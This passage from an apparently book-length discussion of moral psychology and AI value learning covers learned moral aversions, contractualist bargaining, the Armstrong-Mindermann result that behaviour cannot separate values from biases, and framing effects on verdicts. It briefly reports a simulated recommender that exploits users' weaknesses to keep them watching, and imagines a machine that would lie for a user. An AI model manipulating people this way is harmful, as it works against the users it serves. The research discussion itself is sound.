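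Another study that Cushman describes bears more directly on verdicts than the constriction of blood vessels does. People rated how upset they would be by violent acts without harm, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by harm without a violent act, such as seeing a footballer break his leg. Their aversion to the acts strongly predicted whether they would condemn sacrifices like the push, even when the two tasks were two years apart. Their aversion to the harm predicted this weakly or not at all.

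The theory would also explain some of the boxcar results without assuming that anyone follows a moral rule. Cushman suggests that people store values for goals as well as for movements. Setting out to harm someone, even as a step towards something else, has usually ended badly, whereas setting out to divert a train hasn't. This would make harm as a means seem worse than harm as a side effect. Harmful omissions would seem less wrong than harmful acts because the brain attaches values mainly to acts rather than to inaction. He also proposes a test of the theory, which predicts that shoving a man with one's buttocks should seem less wrong than shoving him with one's hands, even with equal force and contact, because it is a less typical way to hurt people.

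None of this shows that past outcomes created the aversions. Ayars (2016) objects that little evidence supports a central prediction of the theory, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge differently when all else is equal. She adds that people learn to avoid many things without thinking them immoral, as when a child who burns a hand on a stove learns to dislike touching stoves but doesn't disapprove of it. Something else must turn an aversion into a moral verdict. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* partly answers the first point by citing studies in which people came to rely more on whichever strategy, weighing costs and benefits or following moral rules, had worked out better before. In those studies, though, people learned from outcomes how to decide, not that a particular act is bad.

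Cushman concedes that the theory covers only some moral norms. People often apply explicit rules, such as dietary laws, deliberately, and the aversion to incest seems to be partly innate. He also cites moral dumbfounding as a sign that people condemn acts they accept as harmless. Royzman and colleagues later found that most people don't accept that the incest between Julie and Mark was harmless, so that evidence is weaker than it looked in 2013.

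### How far to trust a trained intuition

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, the philosopher Railton (2014) defends intuition by pointing to how people acquire it. He argues that brain research shows moral feelings come from a flexible learning system that picks up subtle patterns from experience, one much more capable than the automatic responses psychologists had described.

Greene retells Railton's main example, in which a fictional defence lawyer has put overwhelming evidence before a jury but increasingly senses that she is losing them. She drops her usual detached, meticulous manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Had she reasoned from the strength of her evidence, she would have carried on as before. Her feeling drew on long experience that she couldn't have put into words at the time. Studies of chess experts support the same point. After years of practice, they see that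 certain moves are good and never consider the bad ones that weaker players favour.

Railton thinks intuition also handles the case of Julie and Mark rather well. The night turned out fine for them, but he compares it to playing Russian roulette with their relationship. If he is right, Carla's label may be a sound assessment of a risk she can't describe.

Greene accepts most of this and says that he and Railton differ in emphasis. He argues that good intuitions require good data, meaning experience of a representative range of cases, and a good trainer, meaning feedback that matches the values we hold. Someone who learns to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba, and her instructor also has to know which fish are worth catching. Learning an intuition flexibly doesn't make it flexible in use. People can override their horror at pushing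 the man, for example, but they can't switch it off.

Trolley puzzles fail the first requirement because they reverse the usual link between violence and bad outcomes. Moral disagreements between groups tend to fail the second. A boy whose family praises him for shooting deer and a boy whose family is appalled by it would both have plenty of experience and consistent feedback, but more of the same would only push their intuitions further apart. Greene therefore trusts moral intuitions about everyday cooperation within a group, but not about public controversies or philosophers' puzzles.

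His alternative for unfamiliar problems is to start from an explicit goal and work out which act will achieve it. Railton's side has a good reply, which is that working out consequences requires an accurate picture of the situation, and people are least likely to have one when the situation is new. This difficulty is easy to miss in the footbridge case because we are told that the man's body will stop the trolley. Someone on a real bridge couldn't be sure of that, so a strong reluctance to push people off would serve them well.

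Even so, the quality of the learning system doesn't settle how far to trust a particular verdict. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that philosophers who appeal to their intuitions must therefore still give a reason to trust those intuitions. Engineers who appeal to raters' intuitions must give one too. The 289 people in the kidney survey had presumably never allocated a kidney or learned how such a decision turned out. Their sense that the heavy drinker shouldn't get the kidney probably came from experience with drinkers rather than with transplants.

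### Getting information out of a habit

A habit may contain information that its owner has never put into words. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people can extract some of this information by making up reasons for what they have already done. He accepts that these reasons didn't cause the behaviour, but he calls them a useful fiction because they can still be true of the world.

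One of his examples is a Fijian taboo that forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of these are toxic and especially dangerous to babies, but most mothers don't know this and just follow the taboo. Suppose a mother asks herself why she avoids the food and concludes that it must be dangerous. She has invented a reason that played no part in her behaviour, but it is mostly right. She can use it to work out things the taboo never covered, such as not giving the food to someone who is ill. She will also be wrong about a few species, because the taboo includes some harmless relatives of the toxic ones.

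Cushman compares this with inverse reinforcement learning, the method that taught the robotic wheelchair to keep to the right. Both work backwards from an act $a$ to the desires $d$ and beliefs $b$ that would have made it sensible:

$$P(d, b \mid a) \propto P(a \mid d, b)\,P(d, b)$$

The first term on the right is how likely someone with those desires and beliefs would be to act that way. The second, which matters a great deal, is how plausible those desires and beliefs were to begin with. A woman who recoils from a snake could explain this by supposing that snakes bite or that snakes shoot crossbows. Either belief would make recoiling sensible, but only the belief that snakes bite fits what she knows about animals.

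This changes how someone might use raters' explanations. If Haidt is right, "it would have hurt their family" is poor evidence of what caused Carla's verdict. But on Cushman's account, it may still be a decent guess at what her aversion is good for, which is arguably more useful to learn.

Cushman's critics doubt that people make up reasons for this purpose. In a commentary published with his article, Altay and Mercier argue that people do it to protect their reputations. They cite an experiment in which having to justify a choice made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to. Both groups moved towards what their own society would approve of. If that is typical, a rater's explanation is better evidence of what her audience approves of than of the habit behind her verdict. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that made-up reasons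 sometimes improve people's decisions by making their beliefs less accurate. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how often people make up reasons.

Cushman himself mentions a limit that matters more for value learning. He assumes that instincts, norms and habits are adaptive, so the desires that people extract from them are, on average, ones that promote biological fitness. He leaves it to philosophers to say whether that is the kind of improvement they want. Plenty of people would say no. A habit of distrusting strangers may have helped someone's ancestors survive, and she may still wish she didn't have it. A machine that inferred the purpose of her habit correctly would have learned something she rejects. (Whether a machine can make such inferences from behaviour alone is a separate, formal problem.)

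### Bargains that nobody struck

Social norms raise the question of what made people settle on them. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater, Cushman and colleagues propose that much of morality approximates bargaining. Contractualist theories in philosophy hold that right and wrong depend on what people would agree to. Levine and colleagues turn this idea into a claim about psychology. They think that people's verdicts often estimate what the parties to a conflict would accept if they negotiated, and that people use shortcuts because real negotiation takes too long.

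They illustrate the ideal with a solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are what two people get from a deal, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what they would get without one, Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, and get nothing if they can't agree. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gains nothing and would refuse. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains. Here, each person takes five tokens, which gives them $5 and $10. Levine and colleagues think this is closer to most people's idea of a fair split, and they cite experiments in which people dividing resources reached arrangements close to Nash's solution and considered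 them fair.

The result changes if the second person will get $8 even without a deal. The product is then largest when the first person takes three tokens and the second takes seven. The first person has lost two tokens because the second has a better alternative, even though neither person's needs have changed.

People can save effort by imagining a negotiation, or recalling how similar ones went, instead of holding it. They can also settle on a general standard and reuse it, such as "first come, first served". This standard spares everyone in a bakery from arguing about whose need for bread is greatest, and most of them would accept it if asked. On this view, rules about acts and calculations of welfare are both substitutes for agreement that take less effort.

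If people trade effort against accuracy, they should rely on rules when little is at stake and think harder when a lot is. Wu and colleagues tested this with two stories, each with a low-stakes and a high-stakes version, and 50 people per version (200 in total). In the first story, a doctor faces a queue whose first patient is never the sickest. The patients' symptoms range from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version. In the second, a stranger offers a man named Hank money to paint his ten neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. The offer is $50,000 in the low-stakes version and $5 million in the high-stakes version, and Hank could share it with the neighbours. Participants rated how acceptable each response would be, from 1 to 7.

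| Response | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats the first patient in line | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Doctor treats someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Hank turns the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Hank accepts | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four ratings moved in the predicted direction. But the experiment didn't measure effort, and there are simpler explanations. Someone who imagined the neighbours' reactions in both versions of Hank's story would also find $5 million easier to accept, because each neighbour's share could be a hundred times as large. The results fit equally well with the view that rules hold until the consequences of keeping them become bad enough. And even with $5 million on offer, people rated refusing as more acceptable than accepting.

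The theory also has gaps that its authors acknowledge. It doesn't explain why people condemn acts that seem to have no victim, as Carla does with Julie and Mark. It also has trouble with exploitation. A worker with no other options may agree to terrible conditions for very low pay, and both sides gain from the deal. Bargaining theory predicts this outcome, as it predicts the three tokens, but many people think the deal is wrong.

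Commentaries published with the theory in June 2026 address these gaps. Some discuss animals and future generations, who can't negotiate, and people's disapproval of deals to which every party consented. Another accepts that moral thinking is contractualist but denies that people simulate a bargain. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that the different ways of judging may be less hierarchical than the theory proposes. People still make model-free decisions, and their capacity to compute something better doesn't alone determine which process they use. This objection is serious because if people keep following a rule when they could easily work out what everyone would accept, the rule isn't merely saving them effort.

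Commentators have also asked whether the theory can be falsified. It treats rules, welfare calculations and imagined bargains as approximations to agreement, so almost any single verdict will fit one of them. Predictions about when people switch between them, like the one Wu and colleagues tested, are a better test. The theory has also attracted interest as a guide for AI systems, a use that wouldn't require it to describe human psychology accurately.

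### Extending the habit or its purpose

Greene, Railton, Cushman and Levine disagree about much, but they all treat many moral verdicts as estimates of how an act will turn out or what people would accept. These estimates are reliable in the kinds of situations where the person learned them and doubtful elsewhere. This matters when training a machine on verdicts, because the machine is usually meant to handle cases that nobody has labelled.

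Suppose a machine learns from 10,000 verdicts in which raters condemn people for pushing into queues at shops and stations. The raters may be applying the rule "first come, first served", or they may favour whatever order the people waiting would accept. Both explanations fit the labels, and more labels on ordinary cases won't separate them. If the machine extends the rule to an emergency ward, it will treat a patient with a sprained ankle before a stroke patient who arrived later.

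A few more labels would correct that mistake, because everyone knows how emergency wards work. Cases that are unfamiliar to the raters too are harder. Imagine an AI booking service that joins every queue for medical appointments in a city as soon as it opens, on behalf of 10,000 customers. It never jumps a queue, but everyone else finds the appointments gone. A rater who asks herself whether anyone jumped the queue will label this acceptable, although few of the people left waiting would have agreed to it. Her label adds to the data on unfamiliar cases, but it records her old habit in a case where that habit no longer matches what people would agree to.

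If verdicts are learned estimates, the people who supply a machine's training examples will be poorly prepared to judge the unfamiliar situations that Muehlhauser and Helm feared the machine would create. They may still feel as confident as they do in familiar ones. Lucy's aversion to the shove on the film set, for example, feels the same to her as her aversion to shoves in a playground.

A machine should not always discard the habit and pursue the habit's purpose instead. Suppose a man learned as a child not to lie, because lies got him into trouble. He may now care about honesty for its own sake, and would tell the truth even when a lie was perfectly safe. A machine that traced his habit back to its origin would conclude that he wants to stay out of trouble, and would lie for him whenever it could get away with it. To serve him well, it would have to know that he now values honesty itself,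 which it could not learn from his verdicts on ordinary lies or from the history of his habit.

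## Why verdicts alone cannot separate values from errors

The problem with the honest man's verdicts is general. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even someone who could predict everything a person would do could not work out what that person wants without assuming something about how wants turn into actions.

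### Planners and rewards

The proof concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind the robotic wheelchair. This method infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. The function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants to take it. If a woman walks past two cheap cafés every morning to reach an expensive one, she presumably likes the expensive one better.

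That inference assumes she is good at getting what she wants. Most methods assume that people pick the best action, or pick better actions more often, as Ruth did when she chose between her brother and a stranger. But the woman may walk past the cheap cafés every day because she wrongly believes they are closed. Because this error is systematic, watching her on more mornings won't correct the inference.

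Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which action is best, so nobody can tell from behaviour whether the rewards were doubled, but the difference doesn't matter. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a less trivial ambiguity: even an ideal expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to an adjustment that depends on the situations the expert passes through. Observing the expert in enough different environments can resolve this ambiguity, but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

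They describe a person by two things. The reward function $R$ contains what she wants, and the planner $p$ is the process, with all its biases, that turns her wants into behaviour. Her policy $\pi$ is the full list of what she would do in every situation, so

$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume, in the learner's favor, that it already knows $\pi$ perfectly and only has to work out $p$ and $R$. Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The learner is like someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten and has to work out one of them. Any number is possible, because the other can make up the difference.

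### Three absurd explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann give three planner-reward pairs that sound like cheats, such as one whose planner ignores its own reward function. Each pair fits the woman in the café, or anyone else, perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and outputs her actual behaviour ($p_\pi$) | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway |
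| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward ($p_g$) | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else ($R_\pi$) | She wants to do exactly what she does, mistakes included |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward ($-p_g$) | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else ($-R_\pi$) | She hates everything she does and always does what she hates most |

The pair in the middle row resembles a case in economics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that anyone can take the logarithm of each choice's probability, call it the reward, and fit the behaviour perfectly, even though this reward differs from the true one.

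A machine that adopted the middle pair would help the woman repeat her errors, and one that adopted the bottom pair would try to prevent everything she does. People would reject both explanations, but a machine with data only on her behaviour needs some basis for rejecting them. The obvious basis is that a simpler explanation is available.

### Why simplicity doesn't help much

Science and machine learning rely heavily on the preference for simple explanations, which philosophers call Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The shortest program for any explanation of the woman's behaviour, sensible or not, needs only a few extra lines to print what she would do in each situation, and a few more to wrap that output in any of the three absurd pairs. So the shortest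 program for each absurd pair is at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest explanation of her behaviour.

The same trick produces the opposite of the sensible explanation. A minus sign in front of every reward and another inside the planner cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same and the program hardly grows, but the inferred reward is now the reverse of what she wants. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't rule out these absurd pairs of planner and reward either.

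This result shows only that the absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that simplicity favours the absurd explanations over sensible ones, and they present this as a conjecture. A sensible explanation must record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, as well as the behaviour itself. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation of their behaviour, unlike the absurd ones, has to specify how much the digits changed each price and why they apparently mattered more for chocolate than for wine.

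This part of the argument is much weaker than the theorem. If a person's brain really contains something like wants and biases, a sensible explanation of her behaviour can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate it. The absurd pairs would then be longer, because they reuse that same program and add to it. Even small differences in length can matter, since the standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the choice of programming language affects which explanation is longer, and nothing guarantees that it will be the wrong one, so a difference of a few bits would be a weak basis for distinguishing what a person wants from its exact opposite.

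The harm from a wrong guess can be measured as regret, the gap between the best result a machine could have achieved for someone and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose it must choose between two actions, one worth 1 to the woman and the other −1, without knowing which is which. If it picks the wrong one, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 whichever action she prefers, and no strategy can guarantee less. This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't mean that a real machine would usually do so badly.

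### From actions to verdicts

The theorem is about behaviour in general, but it applies to moral verdicts if we treat being asked about a case as the situation and the verdict as the action. The policy is then the complete list of verdicts a person would give to every case in every wording, $R$ is her values, and the planner is whatever turns those values into verdicts. It follows that no collection of verdicts, however large, rules out any set of values. This supports the third premise of the sceptical argument, that a learner can't tell influences from values, when the learner has only verdicts.

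Each account of moral psychology can be read as a proposal about the planner. For Haidt, the planner is a quick intuition shaped partly by friends and culture. For the rationalists, it applies principles to beliefs about the case. For Cushman, it mixes calculation with stored aversions, and for Levine and colleagues, it estimates what the people involved would accept. A learner will infer different values from the same verdicts depending on which of these planners it assumes. Ruth's answer counted as evidence about how she weighs kin only because the learner assumed that she adds up weighted welfare.

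Psychologists can test these proposals, and their experiments give a learner information that the verdicts don't. But even a complete description of how people reach verdicts wouldn't show which parts of the process are their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want to win his money and have judged from the cards that his hand is weak. Or she may want to lose, because she fancies him and hopes to flatter him, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is strong. Her call is consistent with either explanation. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning could perhaps tell which was right, but only if they already knew which step represented wanting to win.

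The moral version is harder still. Even if experiments proved that people's reluctance to push a man off a bridge comes from a stored aversion, those people might have come to value what began as a habit, as the honest man did.

### A thousand verdicts, no progress

Consider a rater named Tess, who approves of flipping the switch to save five people and condemns pushing a man to save five. Here are two hypotheses about her:

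- The force hypothesis: Tess values saving lives, and she also values not using physical force on others.
- The aversion hypothesis: Tess values only saving lives. She has learned an aversion to pushing people and handling them roughly, and it gets into her answers.

Let $n$ be the number of lives an act saves minus the number it costs, and let $f$ be 1 if the act uses physical force on someone and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the probability that Tess approves is

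$$\sigma(n - 6f)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squashing function that turned differences between scores into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. On the force hypothesis, her values are $n - 6f$, and her planner reports them with some noise. On the aversion hypothesis, her values are just $n$, and her planner subtracts $6f$ before she answers.

| Case | $n$ | $f$ | Chance she approves (force) | Chance she approves (aversion) |
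|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a switch, killing one to save five | 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| Push a man to his death to save five | 4 | 1 | 12% | 12% |
| Push a man to his death to save eight | 7 | 1 | 73% | 73% |

The last two columns have to match, because the verdict depends only on the total. Suppose the learner begins with even odds and Tess condemns the push that saves five. Both hypotheses gave that an 88% chance, so the odds become

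$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.88}{0.88} = 1$$

Every later verdict also multiplies the odds by one, so after a thousand verdicts the learner is still at 50/50. It can estimate the 6 quite precisely by varying the number of lives at stake, but it can't determine whether the 6 belongs to her values or to her errors.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that no cleverer method would do better. Suppose a procedure takes verdicts like Tess's and outputs "force" 70% of the time. Because the verdicts look the same under both hypotheses, it outputs "force" at that rate whichever is true. It is then right 70% of the time if the force hypothesis is true and 30% of the time if the aversion hypothesis is. The two figures can never add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is always 50% or lower.

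The difference between the two hypotheses matters once a machine acts on what it has learned. Suppose a hospital robot could hold down an unwilling man and take blood that would save two patients. Under the force hypothesis, the act scores $2 - 6 = -4$ by Tess's values, and the robot should leave him alone. Under the aversion hypothesis, it scores 2, and the robot should go ahead. Asking Tess for her verdict won't show which hypothesis is right, since both give a 98% probability that she will condemn the act.

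A carefully chosen case could rule out one version of the aversion hypothesis, but not every version. If Tess is happy for someone to shove a willing stunt performer onto an airbag, she can't have an aversion to every shove. But she may have learned an aversion only to shoving people who haven't agreed to it, and then her verdicts would again match those of someone who values other people's freedom from force. For every hypothesis about what she values, there is a hypothesis about a learned aversion that predicts the same verdicts.

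### One assumption breaks the tie

What the learner needs is a normative assumption, which is an assumption about which parts of behaviour express values and which are mistakes, and which the behaviour alone can't supply. Suppose a developer asks Tess, when she is calm and has both cases in front of her, whether the pushing ought to count. The developer assumes that her answer to this question comes from her values and mostly escapes the aversion. Say that people who value not using force answer yes 90% of the time, and people who only have the aversion answer yes 20% of the time. Tess answers yes, and the probability of the force hypothesis becomes

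$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.82$$

One answer has shifted the odds, which a thousand verdicts couldn't do, but the shift depends entirely on the 20% figure. If Haidt is right about post hoc reasoning, the aversion might also make Tess defend her verdict, in which case the figure could be 90% too and the odds would return to even. A developer who believes that only outcomes matter morally could instead assume from the start that any influence apart from the outcome is an error, and would then conclude from the same thousand verdicts that Tess values only lives.

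Defining a value as something a person would still stand by after informed reflection is a normative assumption, because it gives what people say after reflecting authority over the rest of their behaviour. I think most people would accept that assumption. But it doesn't settle how long Tess should reflect, what she should know or who should be with her, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions affects how people assess their own values.

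### Writing the bias into the model

Researchers had begun to put particular biases into the planner before anyone proved the theorem. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. Their tempted agents shrink a reward that is $d$ steps away by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

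where $k$ measures impatience. With $k = 1$ and $d$ in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so $100 today wins. From a month away, $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days like $3.44, so waiting wins. The same person makes a patient plan and then breaks it.

In one test, an agent went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model that Evans and colleagues built, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

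The method works because temptation produces recognizable patterns of behavior. Someone who passes one donut shop, heads for the café and then turns into a second donut shop hasn't taken a sensible route to either kind of food. Tess's aversion, however, produces only verdicts that a value would also produce. There is also a standard formula for impatience but not for an excessive horror of pushing. Even with donuts, the model assumes that the lapse is an error. Someone could still argue that the agent wanted the donut all along and only pretended to head for the café.

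Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In one of their simulations, a driver who plans well ahead merges into traffic in much the same way however much she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver goes off the road to overtake if she cares a lot about speed, but merges normally if she cares less. Watching the most short-sighted driver gave the learner about half of the information it lacked about her preferences, while watching the far-sighted one gave it almost none.

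Human imperfection makes kidney verdicts more informative in a similar way. If everybody always chose the patient with the higher score, the choices would show the order of the patients' scores but not how far apart they are. The Bradley-Terry model estimates those gaps from how often people choose the patient with the lower score.

The benefit depends on having the right model of the bias. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that treated biased people as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Getting the type of bias right was often enough, even if its strength was wrong, but other researchers have proved that in some settings a tiny error in the model can lead to an enormous error about the reward. All the people in these experiments were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that with real people they would have had no record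 of the true rewards to check against. Anyone who tries to verify a model of moral bias has the same problem.

A good model of people's biases can also be used to exploit them. In a simulation in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022), a manipulative video recommender with information about its users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, though they would have been better off doing something else. A recommender that picked the videos users would like best got them to finish about 46%.

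### Learning the bias from data

Why not let the machine learn the biases as well? Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people walking around small grids in search of rewards. Some gave in to temptation, some misjudged risks and some could see only a few steps ahead. Every learner assumed that a person plans in the same way in every grid, and the learners differed in what else they assumed or knew. These are the results for a person who gives in to temptation without foreseeing it:

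| What else the learner had | Share of the possible reward it could obtain | Share of actions it predicted in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption that the person plans perfectly | 86% | 60% |
| Assumption that the person plans well, with random slips | 74% | 59% |
| 7,000 examples with known rewards | 91% | 59% |
| Near-perfect planning as a starting point, then adjustment | 88% | 62% |
| Nothing | 3% | 71% |

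The learner with no further assumption predicted the person best but was the least accurate at inferring her values. This experimental result illustrates the theorem, and it gives reason to doubt that predictive accuracy like Delphi's shows a system has learned people's values.

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but their neural networks approximated planning so roughly that the loss in accuracy outweighed this gain. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) has since reduced this problem by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The network came close to a perfect score on the same benchmark. It also inferred what a simulated robot arm was supposed to do when the arm reliably reached for the wrong place or only gestured towards the goal.

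The method still needs training tasks for which the true rewards are known. The main robot experiments used 1,280 of them, and the method assumes that the behaviour it later interprets comes from the same source as the behaviour it trained on. Nobody knows the true values behind people's verdicts on even one trolley case. A developer could supply them for easy cases, since they can safely assume that raters don't value pointless cruelty, but the rival hypotheses mostly agree on those cases. Tess condemns a shove in the playground whether she values freedom from force or only wants children not to get hurt. Shah and colleagues also concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from easy cases might not carry over to hard ones.

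A further difficulty is that some people's views are still forming. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if someone is gradually learning to act well, her behaviour will in general reveal only her favourite action in each situation, not how she ranks the others. Inferring the full ranking requires a stronger assumption, such as that she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

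### Stepping in instead of watching

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examines what a learner can gain by intervening. It uses simulated users who repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results, which they may misperceive. Suppose an option pays off 80% of the time, but the user notices only half of the successes. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option pays off 40% of the time. The paper proves that nobody can tell these two users apart by watching their choices. In its simulations, a learner that started with 50/50 odds between the two explanations stayed there, and standard classifiers did no better than chance even with 800 choices per user. As in Tess's case, both explanations fit the observed behavior equally well, though here the learner is trying to separate a bias from a fact about the world rather than from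 a value.

Intervention can expose some biases. A user with confirmation bias dismisses results that contradict what she expects, so she sticks with her favourite option longer than an unbiased user would if the learner makes it fail repeatedly. Separating the two types fairly reliably took 16 to 27 rounds. This method fails on the user who overlooks half of her successes, because she notices failures normally. Biechy and colleagues add that so many forced failures would infuriate real people, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for them anyway.

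Moral psychologists intervene more gently by using matched stories, but these can show only that the pushing affects Tess's verdict, not whether she would want it to.

### Do people already share the missing assumptions?

People routinely infer one another's values, and they often agree. When Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the paths of agents who passed donut shops, the participants favoured two explanations, that the agent had given in to temptation or that it was avoiding temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people are good at such inferences. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from watching behaviour.

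Gorman and Armstrong give some examples of these assumptions. If someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, he is probably angry, and that isn't a good thing. Moral values matter more than tastes. A person's idealized values should leave out her unconscious prejudices and fears. Such assumptions seem too obvious to state, and Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too complex for anyone to write by hand.

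In the comments under Armstrong's plain-language account of the proof, one reader argued that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to separate values from errors. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he thought any reward function that ranks the stabbing higher could be discarded. Armstrong replied that ruling out bad reward functions is easy, but that a huge number remain, and that by the time someone has excluded them all, they will have specified the right answer by hand.

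The reader's argument in that exchange looks stronger now than it did then. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing in which people call one another tempted, drunk, biased or confused, so a developer can get many of the shared assumptions without listing them. The theorem still applies because the developer has to assume that what people write about mistakes is a good guide to what the mistakes are, although that assumption is safe for donuts and knives.

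It is much less safe for contested moral cases, where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Tess's friends could all agree that she was sober, sincere and paying attention when she condemned the push, and still disagree about whether her horror of it is a moral insight or a reflex.

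## How the wording and format of a question change the verdict

A developer who wants Tess's verdict on the push has to describe the case to her, and a different wording might change her verdict. A framing effect occurs when people's verdict on the same case changes with how it is described. An order effect occurs when the verdict depends on which cases the person judged first. Unlike a bad smell in one rater's kitchen, the wording of a question reaches every rater who answers it, so it is a plausible candidate for the large, shared influence that the sceptical argument depends on.

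### Two hundred saved, four hundred dead

The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. Two groups read different wordings of the choice.

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Certain programme | "200 people will be saved" | "400 people will die" |
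| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die |
| Share who favoured the certain programme | 72% | 22% |

The outcomes are the same in both columns. A learner trained only on the first group's answers would infer that people dislike gambling with lives, and one trained only on the second group's would infer the opposite.

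*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 published experiments with 49,564 participants, in which the options were described by either their good outcomes or their bad ones. When different people read the two wordings, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. The researchers found signs that weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this cut the estimate to 0.22, which is still twice the uncorrected effect of passing disgust. About 85% of the between-group effects came from the disease problem or close variants of it, so the average is a weaker guide to everyday questions, such as whether it was rude to leave a party early.

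Some philosophers deny that such wordings are equivalent. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would be a good reason to prefer that programme. McDonald and colleagues reply that this objection has to be made case by case, and that framing effects still show that judgments are unreliable wherever the two descriptions are equivalent.

### One number, two conclusions

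Philosophers argue about these effects because moral intuitionists hold that certain moral judgments need no support from other beliefs. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, argued that framing effects undermine this view. Suppose someone would call diverting a trolley wrong when the question describes it as killing one person, but right when the question describes it as saving five. At least one of those verdicts is mistaken, even if we can't tell which. He concluded that, since framing effects occur in many circumstances and we ought to know this, moral intuitions in those circumstances aren't justified until we can infer them from something else.

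Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts that a sufficiently unreliable intuition needs support, but asks how often the framing decides the verdict. She counts order effects as framing effects, and discusses an experiment in which participants judged a man who lies to a woman buying his faulty car. They judged three versions, in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Lying to the friend was rated worse than lying to the stranger by 88% of participants when the stranger came first, and by 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton treats this 22-point gap as the chance that a participant would have answered differently in the other order.

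In the significant effects Demaree-Cotton collected, verdicts differed between framings by about 20 percentage points on average, so she estimates that about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same under the other framing. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of error. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is good enough for provisional trust, though she admits her intuition about the cut-off isn't very strong.

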